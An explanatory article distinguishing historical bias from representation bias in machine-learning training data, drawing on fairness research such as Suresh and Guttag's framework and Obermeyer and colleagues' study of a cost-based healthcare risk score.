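# How historical discrimination enters training data, and how it relates to representation bias

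## What historical bias and representation bias mean

Historical bias and representation bias are two problems with training data, the recorded examples from which a machine learning system learns to make predictions. Historical bias is past or present injustice that enters the system through its data, which can happen even when every record is accurate. Representation bias occurs when the data include too few examples of some part of the population for the system to work well on it. A bank's records can have both. If the bank's female customers earn less than men because employers underpay them, accurate income records carry that underpayment into any lending model trained on them. If the records also include hardly anyone over eighty, the model has little data for assessing an eighty-five-year-old applicant.

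Historical bias and representation bias need different repairs, but the phrase "biased data" doesn't distinguish between them. Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, describe an exercise with 37 students on a graduate course, all of whom had studied machine learning before. After a 45-minute lecture on how design choices cause harm, small teams picked a field such as lending or child welfare, named a harm and looked for its cause. Several teams blamed biased data and proposed more comprehensive data collection. That helps when there are too few examples, but it does nothing about the underpaid women, because the new records would show the same pay.

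### What a model learns from

In its simplest form, a training set is a table. Each row is one case, often a person. Most columns hold features, the recorded inputs such as age or occupation. One column holds the target variable, the quantity the model should learn to predict. Each row's entry in that column is its label.

The UCI Adult dataset is one example. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that rely on it, and traced its rows to a 1994 United States Census Bureau survey. Each of its 48,842 rows describes one person by 14 attributes, including age, race and sex. The label records whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

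The model is a formula with adjustable numbers, which training usually corrects step by step. An algorithm computes the formula's prediction for each row, measures how far it is from the label (the loss), and adjusts the numbers to reduce the average loss over the whole table. Developers then check the model on rows they held back and apply it to the use population, the people someone wants predictions about.

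It matters that the algorithm works on an average. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, treat the data as a mixture of groups, which makes the overall loss a weighted sum:

R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + …

Here R₁ is the average loss within group 1 and α₁ is that group's share of the data. Suppose 95% of the recordings used to train a speech recogniser come from native speakers and 5% from everyone else. If an adjustment cuts the error rate by one percentage point for native speakers and raises it by ten for the others, the average changes by −0.95 + 0.50 = −0.45 points, so training keeps the adjustment.

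A model's high accuracy on a group is not evidence that the dataset is free of historical bias. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) names two potential sources of bias against women in UCI Adult: the dataset has too few women, and being a woman is correlated with a lower income. Ding and colleagues nonetheless found that a standard model was right 92.7% of the time on women and 91.4% on Black people, compared with 85% overall. In 1994 an income of $50,000 was at the 89th percentile for women, so a model that predicted that no woman earned more than $50,000 would have been right about 89% of the time. Most of the standard model's accuracy on women is therefore due to how few of them were well paid.

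### From a question to a table

An organisation's goal is seldom recorded directly in data, so someone first has to turn it into a variable that a model can predict. Passi and Barocas (2019) describe this process in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*. It often relies on a proxy, a recorded quantity that stands in for something else. A lender, for example, wants creditworthy customers. But Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) point out in the *Introduction* to their textbook on fairness and machine learning that creditworthiness is a construct that grew out of the problem of extending credit, not a trait like blood type. So the lender uses whether past borrowers repaid as a proxy.

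In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2021) follow an imaginary loan-approval system through the steps that follow. The team chooses a target population, such as the residents of one state or people who have applied for loans before. It draws a sample, perhaps from public records or a survey, and decides what to record about each person, such as debts, income, number of credit cards and occupation. It then encodes the data by filling gaps in credit histories with estimates, grouping medical specialities under "physician", and rescaling income to run from 0 to 1. Out of 1,000 people, the team might use data from 600 for training, 100 for choosing between versions of the model, and 300 for the final test. People make choices at every step, and any of these choices can make the data a less accurate description of the people in it.

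### Three worlds

In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2021) classify bias with a diagram of three worlds: the world as it should and could be, the world as it is, and the world according to data. Societal bias is the difference between the first and the second. Statistical bias is the difference between the second and the third, caused by unrepresentative sampling or measurement error.

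Their lending examples show how to use the diagram. Suppose a lender compiles complete and accurate incomes for its applicants, and the women among them systematically receive lower wages. Anyone who compared the table with the applicants' payslips would find no discrepancy. There is no statistical bias to find, and the societal bias is all there. Now take applicants from immigrant communities who have borrowed and repaid through informal lending. A table that counts only loans from formal banking institutions understates their record. Here the table and the world disagree, and better bookkeeping could close the gap. (The lender's table also has no outcome at all for people it turned down, since nobody can observe whether they would have repaid. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels.)

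Societal bias can also cause statistical bias. Where police watch people of colour more closely, a crime by one of them is more likely to end in an arrest, so a dataset that uses arrests to measure crime misrepresents the world as it is. If someone could measure crime perfectly, this statistical bias would disappear, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that the societal bias would remain, because crime rates reflect unequal social structures and societal bias affects even how crime is defined.

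Identifying societal bias requires a moral judgement, which checking the data against records cannot supply. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes this judgement in its definition of historical bias, which is present when a variable that matters for the task depends on a sensitive characteristic "but in principle it should not". People disagree about when that is so, and so they will disagree about whether an accurate dataset is biased. Whether a model should reproduce bias also depends on its purpose. *Bias in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts predicting a bank's decisions with supporting them. A model that predicts the decisions should reproduce the bank's prejudices, because it would otherwise be inaccurate, but the same prejudices are a fault in a model that advises the loan officer.

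### Historical, representation and measurement bias

Suresh and Guttag classify seven sources of harm by the stage at which each enters, and the first three concern the data. They define historical bias as arising when the world as it is or was leads to a model with harmful outcomes, even if the data are perfectly measured and sampled. Historical bias can come from accurate records, as in an example that *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats from a 2016 AI Now report, in which someone predicts career success using promotion records from an industry that systematically promoted men instead of women.

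Representation bias occurs when the sample under-represents part of the population and the model then fails to generalise well to it. This can happen when developers define the wrong population, for example by training a model on data from Boston and using it in Indianapolis, or by training it on thirty-year-old data from Boston and using it there today. It can also happen when the sampling is uneven. Data on an infectious disease, for instance, may cover only people who seemed ill enough for further screening. A group may also simply be small. If 5% of adults aged 18 to 40 are pregnant, and so are 5% of the people in a medical dataset for that age range, the model will probably still do worse on pregnant patients because it has less data on them.

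The pregnancy example sits awkwardly in the three-worlds diagram. The table matches the world, so there is no statistical bias in Mitchell and colleagues' sense, and yet there is representation bias. A representative sample is no guarantee against it. (Surveys of the field draw these boundaries in different places.)

Measurement bias is a fault in what a dataset's columns record. Features and labels are usually proxies, and they introduce bias when they oversimplify the real thing or track it less accurately for one group than for another. Suresh and Guttag imagine a firm that measures work quality at several factories by counting errors. If inspectors visit one factory far more often, they will find more errors there, even if the work there is no worse. In medicine, a diagnosis often stands in for having a condition, but it is a poor proxy for groups whose illness doctors tend to miss. When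 the faulty column is the target variable, the problem is also called label bias.

Their other four sources of bias are aggregation bias (using one model for groups that need different ones), learning bias (modelling choices that widen performance gaps), evaluation bias (benchmark data that do not resemble the population the model is used on) and deployment bias (a mismatch between the problem a model is meant to solve and how people use it).

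### Why more data helps one model and not another

Suresh and Guttag introduce their framework with two invented cases. In the first, a medical researcher trains a model on a hospital's records to detect heart attacks, and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the data include too few women who had heart attacks, so she adds more such records and retrains the model, and its performance for women improves. In the second, a co-worker builds a model to predict from a résumé whether a candidate would make a suitable lab technician, using ratings that people gave to candidates as labels. The model predicts suitability much less often for women than for men, so he too collects many more samples of women, but the model's behaviour does not change.

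In the heart attack case, the labels were correct, but too few of them were for women. Each new record of a woman's heart attack gave the algorithm another example of how one looks in women, and gave women's cases more weight in the average error that training reduces. In the hiring case, the labels were biased against women. Suppose the raters approve 60% of qualified men and 40% of equally qualified women. A model trained on two hundred qualified women learns an approval rate near 40% for them, and with twenty thousand it learns a rate very close to 40%. The extra data reduces random error but does not correct the raters' prejudice.

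Suresh and Guttag put the same point in terms of functions. A function *s* draws a sample from the population, while functions *r* and *t* turn the real features and the real outcome into the recorded ones. Collecting more records changes only *s*, so a fault in *t*, such as prejudiced rating, affects the new records too. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) finds that more records of a vulnerable group can harm it when the labels are biased. Fixing such a fault requires changing how people rate candidates or what the model predicts. Collecting more records doesn't fix historical bias either, because the inequality is in the population from which *s* draws. Suresh and Guttag suggest that deliberate over- or under-sampling may counter it, but the sample would then no longer match the population.

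Real cases are harder to classify. Adding women's records fixed the heart attack detector only because women's heart attacks had been labelled correctly, and Suresh and Guttag cite research on gender disparities in diagnoses that require doctors to assess pain. If a hospital had sent women home with undiagnosed heart attacks, its records would list them as free of the condition, and the researcher, like her co-worker, could not have fixed her model by adding more women's records. The hiring case is not purely historical bias either. Suresh and Guttag treat human ratings as proxies for something unmeasured, which makes the fault measurement bias, although the prejudice behind the ratings is societal.

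### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

All these biases affect what goes into a model's predictions. Researchers use separate terms for the harms that result. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues define allocational harms as those that arise when a system distributes resources or opportunities, such as loans, unfairly between social groups. Representational harms arise when a system shows some groups less favourably than others, demeans them or fails to recognise that they exist. *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) gives examples from search engines, which returned more images of men than of women for "doctor", and pornographic websites for "Black girls" but not for "white girls".

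The heart attack detector doesn't fit either description well. Women get the same test as men, but it works worse for them. *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory* (2025) treats quality-of-service harms as a separate category, which seems to suit the detector better.

Generative AI has made harms of representation more pressing. In *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI*, Engelmann and Susser (2026) observe that a credit-scoring model assesses people within one narrow task, whereas a chatbot or an image generator can portray any group in any setting. They also argue that accuracy is the wrong standard for such portrayals, partly because even an accurate one can help keep a harmful hierarchy in place. Their argument is close to the definition of historical bias. For example, an image generator that draws nearly every nurse as a woman may match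 workforce statistics and still pass on the stereotype.

Representation bias means that the data contain too few examples of a group, while a harm of representation arises from how a system portrays a group. Either can occur without the other. For example, too few records from a small community can get its members refused loans, in which case representation bias causes a harm of allocation. The terms are easy to confuse because published work uses "representation" in several senses. *Unmasking LAION-5B* (2026), an audit of a very large image dataset, uses "representational bias" for unbalanced numbers of people from different groups. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) distinguishes another sense, a system's internal representations, and notes that unfairness in those can lead to harms of representation or allocation.

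## How surveys relate the two biases

The main surveys of bias in machine learning define historical bias in similar words, because they borrow from one another, but they disagree about how it relates to representation bias. Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019), an earlier version of their 2021 framework, lists the two as separate items among six sources of harm and notes that one application can suffer from several at once. Its example of historical bias is an image search. In 2018 women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies, so a search for "CEO" that returned 5% women would have been accurate. Suresh and Guttag leave it to the people affected, among others, to judge whether such results would also have been harmful. Google changed its results to show more women. The paper's example of representation bias is ImageNet, a collection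 of 1.2 million labelled photographs, of which about 45% come from the United States and 2.1% from India. A classifier trained on them was worse at recognising a bridegroom in photographs from India or Pakistan than in Western ones.

*A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) reuses Suresh and Guttag's definitions and examples of historical and representation bias. It puts them at the top of a much longer list, which has separate entries for sampling bias and population bias (when a platform's users differ from the people a researcher wants to study). In Suresh and Guttag's scheme, sampling bias and population bias would both count as representation bias.

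Listing the two biases separately doesn't show whether one can cause the other. In *Representation Bias in Data*, Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2021) name historical bias as one cause of representation bias, along with faulty sampling and skew in the underlying population. They quote Mehrabi and colleagues' definition and reuse the CEO example, with the share of women updated to 8.1%. The example fits their account, since photographs of female CEOs are scarce because few CEOs are women. But historical bias can also affect data in which no group is scarce. For example, a bank can hold complete records on as many women as men and still have historical bias in its income column.

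Historical discrimination is also hard to distinguish from skew. Shahbazi and colleagues illustrate skew with the United States population, which is about 7% of Asian descent and 75% White, and they see no discriminatory motive behind such a distribution. Fortune 500 CEOs are also a skewed population. The two cases differ only in how they came about, which can't be determined from counts alone.

*Bias in Data-driven AI Systems* (Ntoutsi, Fafalios and colleagues, 2020) starts instead from society, where institutions can follow their ordinary procedures and still favour some groups without anyone intending it. Bias then shows up in data through features that correlate with a sensitive characteristic and through under- or over-representation. The paper's example of correlation is a minority that happens to like red cars. If aggressive drivers like red cars too, an insurer that charges more for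 red cars will charge the minority more. The paper treats misrepresentation as a particular concern when it affects groups that already face prejudice, because the resulting decisions can deepen the disadvantage that skewed the data.

Two more recent papers, neither of them a survey, keep these categories and model how they work. Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025), in *ProbLog4Fairness*, write historical, measurement and label bias as short programs in a probabilistic logic language, so that developers can state which bias they think their data have. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, treat representation bias as unequal uncertainty. A lender with few records of a group, often because the group was excluded in the past, makes less confident predictions about its members. Lee, Padh and colleagues distinguish this from cases in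 which institutions watch a group too closely.

### Four possible relations

**History can cause under-representation.** Lenders that turned a group away for decades have few records of its members. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on those records may overstate the risk of lending to the group because it has so few examples of members repaying loans.

**History can cause over-representation.** Ntoutsi and colleagues give the example of Black people in drug arrest records. The extra records don't make a model more accurate about Black people, because they partly reflect police attention. Suresh and Guttag instead use arrests to illustrate measurement bias, and both descriptions can be right. In a table with one row per arrest, heavy policing of a group adds rows, so the group is over-represented. If the table instead has one row per resident and a column for past arrests, each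 group can have the right share of rows, but heavy policing inflates the arrest column for the group.

**Each bias can occur without the other.** The bank with equal numbers of men and women has historical bias but no shortage of women. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment that shows the reverse, using data unrelated to society. Researchers sampled points at random from a picture of a cat and labelled each by whether it fell inside the cat's body. They then deleted the points from a patch containing an ear and trained several classifiers on the rest. The outline the classifiers learned ran straight across the gap. They missed fewer than 5% of the points inside the body overall, but as many as 54% within the patch. When the researchers instead deleted a patch far from the outline, performance there differed from the rest of the picture by only about 4%. The missing data caused serious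 errors only where the classifiers couldn't fill the gap from its surroundings.

**Historical discrimination and representation bias can produce the same correlation.** *Bias on Demand*, a 2023 paper by Joachim Baumann and colleagues, makes this point and is included in Baumann's dissertation, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*. Imagine a table of 60 men and 40 women. Half the men earn $20,000 and half earn $40,000, an average of $30,000. Thirty of the women earn $20,000 and ten earn $40,000, an average of $25,000. This table could result from discrimination, if there are only 40 women and employers underpay ten who would otherwise earn $40,000. It could also result from representation bias, if there are 60 women, paid exactly as the men are, and whoever compiled the table missed 20 of the well-paid ones. Adding the missing women would close the gap in the second case, but in the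 first case no women are missing.

### A generator of biased data

Baumann and colleagues built a program that generates artificial data and lets the user set the strength of each bias. It generates both the true values and the recorded ones, whereas researchers working with real data usually don't know the true values.

In slightly simplified notation, A is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. R is a resource such as salary. S is an underlying score, such as a borrower's ability to repay on time, and Y is the outcome, which depends on whether S exceeds a cut-off c. The program first works out what happens in the world:

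R = N₁ − h₁A

S = aR − h₂A + N₂

Y = 1 if S > c, otherwise 0

The N terms are random variation between people, and a sets how much the resource matters. The program then works out what someone writes down. These recorded proxies have a prime:

R′ = R − m₁A + N₃

S′ = S − m₂A + N₄

Y′ = 1 if S′ > c, otherwise 0

A last parameter, u, sets the size of the disadvantaged group in the data relative to the majority.

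| Parameter | Effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Lowers the group's actual resources | Historical bias on a feature |
| h₂ | Lowers the group's actual outcomes at a given level of resources | Historical bias on the outcome |
| m₁ | Makes the records understate the group's resources | Measurement bias on a feature |
| m₂ | Makes the records understate the group's outcomes | Measurement bias on the label (label bias) |
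| u | Leaves fewer of the group in the data as it falls | Representation bias |

(The full version has one more feature, such as the part of a city where someone lives, which can depend on both the resource and the group.)

When the program shrinks the disadvantaged group, it keeps the members with the fewest resources, so its representation bias works like the 20 missing women in the pay table. It is less suited to studying what happens when a model has too few examples to learn from, because the resource has the same weight, a, in both groups. A model that has learned the pattern for the majority has also learned most of the pattern for the minority. Accordingly, Baumann and colleagues say that removing members of a group at random is not enough by itself to create disparities. That holds in their equations, but it wouldn't hold for pregnant patients if the same symptom meant something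 different in them.

### Why the label cannot reveal its own bias

Putting the equation for S into the one for S′ gives

S′ = aR − (h₂ + m₂)A + N₂ + N₄

The historical parameter h₂ and the measurement parameter m₂ appear only as a sum. If h₂ is 5 and m₂ is 0, members of the group repay less often than other people with the same resources. If h₂ is 0 and m₂ is 5, they repay just as often, but the records are wrong. As long as the total random variation is the same, the recorded labels follow the same distribution in both cases, so no algorithm can tell them apart from the table, however many rows it has.

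Suppose the cut-off is 50 and a woman would score 52 without any bias. Losing five points to either hardship or unfair record-keeping would lower her score to 47, and the table would list her as having failed to repay.

Baumann and colleagues take their lending example from Reuben Binns. In it, a bank's records show that women repay less often than men. Women may have less money to repay with because of structural discrimination, or the bank's clerks may give men more time to pay, so that a man and a woman who are equally late end up with different records. Someone would have to look at how the clerks treat late payers to find out which explanation is right. Testing the model won't help, because a real bank has only the recorded outcomes. In the simulations with lenient clerks, the model's accuracy on the true outcomes fell as m₂ rose, but that fall wouldn't show up in a real bank's tests.

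Adriaensen and colleagues face a related limit. In one of their example programs, prejudice leads a lender to refuse 10% of the people in a poor neighbourhood who could repay. If developers supply that figure, the algorithm can infer from the lender's decisions who could repay. If it has to learn both the size of the bias and the classifier, more than one combination fits the data equally well, and some may include a biased classifier. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore set the figure from knowledge of the field, or estimate it from a small set of cases with both biased and unbiased labels.

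Historical and measurement bias in a feature are easier to tell apart, provided the label is accurate. For example, a college may have test scores for its students and reliable records of how well they did later. If poor schooling has lowered one group's actual skills, students from different groups with equal scores will do about equally well. If the test understates that group's skills, its members will do better than other students with the same score. In Baumann and colleagues' admissions simulation, models handled a biased test well when their inputs included each applicant's group, but not when the researchers withheld that information.

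### Whether accurate data can be biased

Suresh and Guttag's definition of historical bias implies that a dataset without errors can still be biased, but their formal account is less clear. The 2019 version attributes historical bias, like measurement bias, to the recording functions r and t. But if measurement is perfect, r and t change nothing, so they can't be the source of the bias. The account works only if the "ideal" features and outcomes that r and t start from are those of a just world. Whether accurate data count as biased therefore depends on whether one compares them with the actual world or a just one.

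Sorelle Friedler, Carlos Scheidegger and Suresh Venkatasubramanian described this choice as one between worldviews. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2021) explains and criticises their scheme, using hiring as the example. The construct space holds the qualities an employer would like to judge, such as a candidate's ability to sell. The observed space holds what the employer can see, such as a CV, and the decision space holds the resulting predictions. Under the worldview "What You See Is What You Get", CVs are a good guide to ability, so a gap between two groups' CVs reflects a real gap in ability. The opposing worldview is that observation itself widens the gap. People often combine it with an axiom, "We're All Equal", that the groups do not differ in the construct space. If both are true, the employer should select the same proportion of each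 group, a condition known as statistical parity.

Neither worldview has an obvious place for accurate records of injustice. Underpaid women really do have less money, so the groups are not equal in the construct space. The records are also correct, so what you see is what you get. Friedler and colleagues saw that "equal" could refer to people's potential rather than their present abilities, but did not separate the two meanings because doing so would lead to "the same mathematical outcome".

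Hertweck and colleagues object that the moral outcome may differ. They add an earlier stage, the potential space, for the abilities people could develop from birth. Schools, parents' money and family connections then turn similar potential into different abilities, which Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias. With this stage, someone can believe that two groups have equal potential without believing that they now have equal skills.

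Baumann and colleagues build on this and argue that speaking of historical bias only makes sense if one assumes equal potential. That seems too strong, because an employer who pays a woman less than a man for the same work treats her unjustly, whatever anyone believes about innate talent.

Life's bias is also not always unjust. Hertweck and colleagues give the example of parents who read bedtime stories to their children. If this is more common in some cultures, groups may end up with different abilities, which some philosophers do not consider unjust. Under Hertweck and colleagues' definition, extra medical spending on a population with a high risk of a genetic disease is also life's bias, although it makes people more equal. Theories of justice differ on which inequalities are unjust. Luck egalitarians object to every inequality that people are not responsible for, while John Rawls accepted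 some that stem from natural talent, provided they benefit the worst-off.

Even when everyone agrees that the data record an injustice, basing decisions on them can still be fair. Hertweck and colleagues imagine a severe congenital disease that would be equally common in every group if polluted air during pregnancy didn't raise the risk. Discrimination has left one group living near the factories. A perfectly accurate test identifies which fetuses have the disease, and a treatment cures them but causes recurrent migraines. Treating both groups at the same rate would mean leaving some sick children untreated or giving some healthy ones migraines. The fair policy is to follow the test exactly, even though one group's higher disease rate comes from a gross injustice.

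Their other case is the opposite. After a flood, each rescue drone saves more people in a crowded city than in the suburbs. A different group mostly lives in the suburbs because its members mildly prefer to live near each other. If the drones go where they save the most lives, the suburban group has perhaps a tenth of the city's chance of rescue. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for more equal chances, even though no injustice separated the groups.

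They concede that the drone case is weaker, and anyone who thinks the right choice is always the one that saves the most lives will reject it. The disease case is stronger because nobody in it has grounds to complain, but it assumes a perfect test. If the test makes mistakes, someone has to decide who will bear them. Still, one sound counterexample refutes a general rule. It is reasonable to call accurate data biased when they record an injustice, but that does not establish that a model should predict equal rates for every group.

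### Accurate predictions and corrective decisions

In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making*, Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2021) would have the model's predictions reflect injustice accurately and correct for it in the decision rule, which turns predictions into decisions. In the three-worlds picture, the prediction task is to get from the data to the world as it is, which means dealing with sampling and measurement errors, and the decision task is to get from there to the world as it should be.

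Their example is an employment agency that offers training to jobseekers who are likely to be out of work six months later. Suppose it has 50 places for 100 men and 100 women, and that, because employers discriminate, 60 of the women and 40 of the men will still be unemployed. An agency with an accurate model can divide the places in proportion to need, giving 30 to women and 20 to men. If its developers force the model to predict unemployment equally often for each sex, each gets 25 places, so women lose five. An agency with different principles, such as giving priority to jobseekers in the greatest hardship, could also use the accurate forecast.

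When a bad prediction brings help, this is a good argument against adjusting predictions. It relies on a decision-maker who wants to correct the injustice, whom Kuppler and colleagues describe as "(hopefully) benevolent". Austria's public employment service also scored jobseekers on their chances of finding work. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, its algorithm gave lower scores to women, older people and disabled people, which reduced their access to support. Even if those scores described the labour market correctly, the rule for using them directed help away from people with poor prospects.

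In some systems the decision rule is also hard to identify. An image search for CEOs has one if the engine first gathers relevant photographs and then chooses which to display, and Google could intervene in that choice. But users see the results directly, with no official in between, so any correction has to be made in what the system shows.

Prediction and decision are harder to separate when decisions affect what data is collected for later predictions. Kuppler and colleagues assign representation bias to the prediction task, but a bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. Lee and colleagues therefore consider a decision rule that makes a loan more likely when the model is very uncertain about the applicant, so that the bank learns about people it used to exclude. The rule responds to uncertainty and doesn't favor any group as such. However, it introduces chance, so Lee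 and colleagues warn that two similar applicants could get different decisions, which might breach European discrimination law.

The division of labour also needs a trustworthy label. An employment agency can check whether someone is still out of work, but the bank with the lenient clerks can't check its records of late payment in the same way, because they look the same whether women are poorer or the clerks are unfair. If the bank wrongly assumes that women are poorer, it might offer them smaller loans or longer terms instead of applying the same deadlines to everyone.

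## Choosing what to predict

The bank with lenient clerks has faulty records of who repaid on time. A target variable can also mislead when every entry is correct, if it measures something other than what the organisation cares about. For example, a hospital that wants to find patients who need extra help has accurate records of what each patient's care cost. If doctors have spent less on one group than on equally sick people outside it, a model that predicts cost will rank that group too low.

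Researchers use the term "problem formulation" for translating a goal into a target variable, which happens before anyone draws a sample. Once a team decides to predict cost, unequal spending will affect the model no matter how many patients the team later adds to the data. Passi and Barocas describe three ways the choice of target can disadvantage a group. The quality an employer looks for may be less common in the group. The records may measure that quality less accurately for the group. Or the available features may predict it less well for the group, so its members suffer more errors.

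Sometimes the problem is the goal. Some American universities predict how large a discount would persuade each applicant to enrol. In an example that Passi and Barocas take from a magazine article, a university splits a $20,000 scholarship for one poor student into four smaller awards for wealthier students, who pay the rest of their tuition and bring in an extra $240,000 over four years. Poorer applicants can lose aid this way even if every prediction is accurate.

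Even with the goal and the data fixed, the definition of the target can change who benefits. Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2024), in *FairTargetSim*, present a hiring simulator that uses real people's results on cognitive tests. The user moves sliders to set how much memory, reasoning, attention and two other traits matter in a "good" employee. The program computes a weighted score for everyone, labels 100 people from the top 15% as good employees, and trains a model to find others like them. When users set the sliders in two different ways, the two models often select very different proportions of men and women, although the people and their test results are the same. (Real employers usually point to current staff whom they rate highly, which brings in the managers' own biases as well.)

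### How a company negotiated its target

Passi and Barocas draw on six months of fieldwork in 2017, during which one of them worked as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce company. They follow a project at one of the company's subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp. CarCorp collects the details of people who want a car loan but have poor or short credit histories, and sells these "leads" to car dealers. The project manager wanted to improve the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

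Nobody had a definition of quality. Some staff thought it depended on a person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They eventually agreed that a good lead was someone the dealer could finance. Since dealers had different rules for approving loans, the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve them. That required records of dealers' past decisions, and few dealers shared them.

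CarCorp had approximate credit scores for about 100,000 people, roughly a tenth of its leads. Its analysts believed that a score above 500 greatly improved someone's chances of approval, so the team changed the target again, to whether each of the remaining people had a score above 500. Many of the known scores were given only as a range from 476 to 525, so the actual score could be on either side of 500. Near 500, the models did barely better than chance. Free tax data didn't help, and the team couldn't tell whether commercial data would help without buying it. Two months later the company halted the project.

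Each change of target would have affected different people. If CarCorp had matched people with dealers, almost everyone might have reached some dealer, but the matches would have followed whatever prejudices had shaped the dealers' earlier decisions. With the cut-off at 500, people below it might never have reached any dealer, even one who had lent to people like them before. But dealers might have received applicants above 500 whom they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't think either version is clearly fairer. They also report that the team never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice, which depended mostly on what data the company had and what more data would cost.

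This project never produced a working model, but Passi and Barocas saw similar negotiations in other projects at the company. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports much the same from interviews with 15 data scientists in education and healthcare. The interviewees usually started from the data they had and looked for a target in it. They wanted a target that was valid, but also simple, easy to predict, usable elsewhere and feasible with their resources. When a candidate failed one of these tests, they replaced it or combined several outcomes into one. The cost of care is an attractive target by most of these standards, since insurers already record it in detail.

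### A score for finding patients who need help

Many American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra appointments and a dedicated team of nurses. The programmes are expensive, so the health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients. By industry estimates, they apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), studied a widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital. They obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015, along with the patients' medical records and insurance claims. The algorithm computed each year's score from the previous year's claims, which included age, sex, diagnoses, medication and costs, but it did not use race. The hospital automatically identified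 patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment, and asked the doctors of those above the 55th to consider whether the programme would help them.

Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, so the score did not measure need equally well for both groups. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26.3% more than the White patients' average of 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score. Based on earlier medical studies, the difference in diabetes alone corresponded to a 30% difference in mortality.

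Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated what would happen without this gap. They compared a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it and swapped the two if the White patient was healthier. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the share of Black patients among those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

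### Accurate for cost, wrong for need

The algorithm was trained to predict a patient's total medical spending in the coming year, and it did so about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients with the median score, spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Comparing the scores with actual spending would therefore have shown little sign of bias against Black patients.

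The bias arose because the health system spent less on Black patients than on similarly sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the gap was $1,801 per year. When Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same specific illnesses, it was still $1,144. Black patients also had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. A comparison of average spending would have hidden these differences, because Black patients were sicker and so cost more on average ($8,442 against $7,540).

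Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage doesn't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to travel to appointments or take time off work, and that discrimination and distrust also reduce how much care Black patients get. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

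An invented example shows how such a gap changes a ranking. Groups A and B each have 40 patients: ten with three chronic conditions, ten with four, ten with five and ten with six. The health system spends $2,000 per condition on patients in group A and $1,500 per condition on patients in group B.

| Chronic conditions | Cost of a patient in group A | Cost of a patient in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
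| 5 | $10,000 | $7,500 |
| 4 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| 3 | $6,000 | $4,500 |

Suppose a model predicts these costs exactly and a programme has 40 places. If the programme enrols the patients with the highest predicted costs, it takes everyone who costs at least $8,000, which means 30 people from group A and 10 from group B. If it enrolled those with the most conditions instead, it would take 20 from each group. Selecting by cost therefore gives ten places to people in group A with four conditions rather than to people in group B with five.

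If a group's spending per condition is r and the cut-off is t, a patient with H conditions gets a place when rH ≥ t, or H ≥ t/r. Here t/r is 4 for group A and 5.3 for group B, so a patient in group A needs 4 conditions and a patient in group B needs 6. The model predicts spending without error, and within each group it ranks patients perfectly by how sick they are.

The type of bias here depends on what the column is meant to measure. It accurately records spending, and the unequal spending is historical bias. If it is meant to measure need, it has label bias, because it systematically understates the illness of group B. Representation bias does not explain the hospital's problem well, because the algorithm predicted Black patients' costs well even though only about one patient in eight was Black.

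For the same reason, adjusting a model to be fair about cost doesn't make it fair about health. *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes* (2020) reports that, in data Obermeyer and colleagues released, making the cost predictions fair left other measures of health unfair. Treating health as an unobserved quantity that influences several recorded measures, including cost, largely solved the problem.

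### Trying other targets

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up during the year. The researchers tested each model on patients left out of training and looked at the 3% with the highest scores.

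| Target | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

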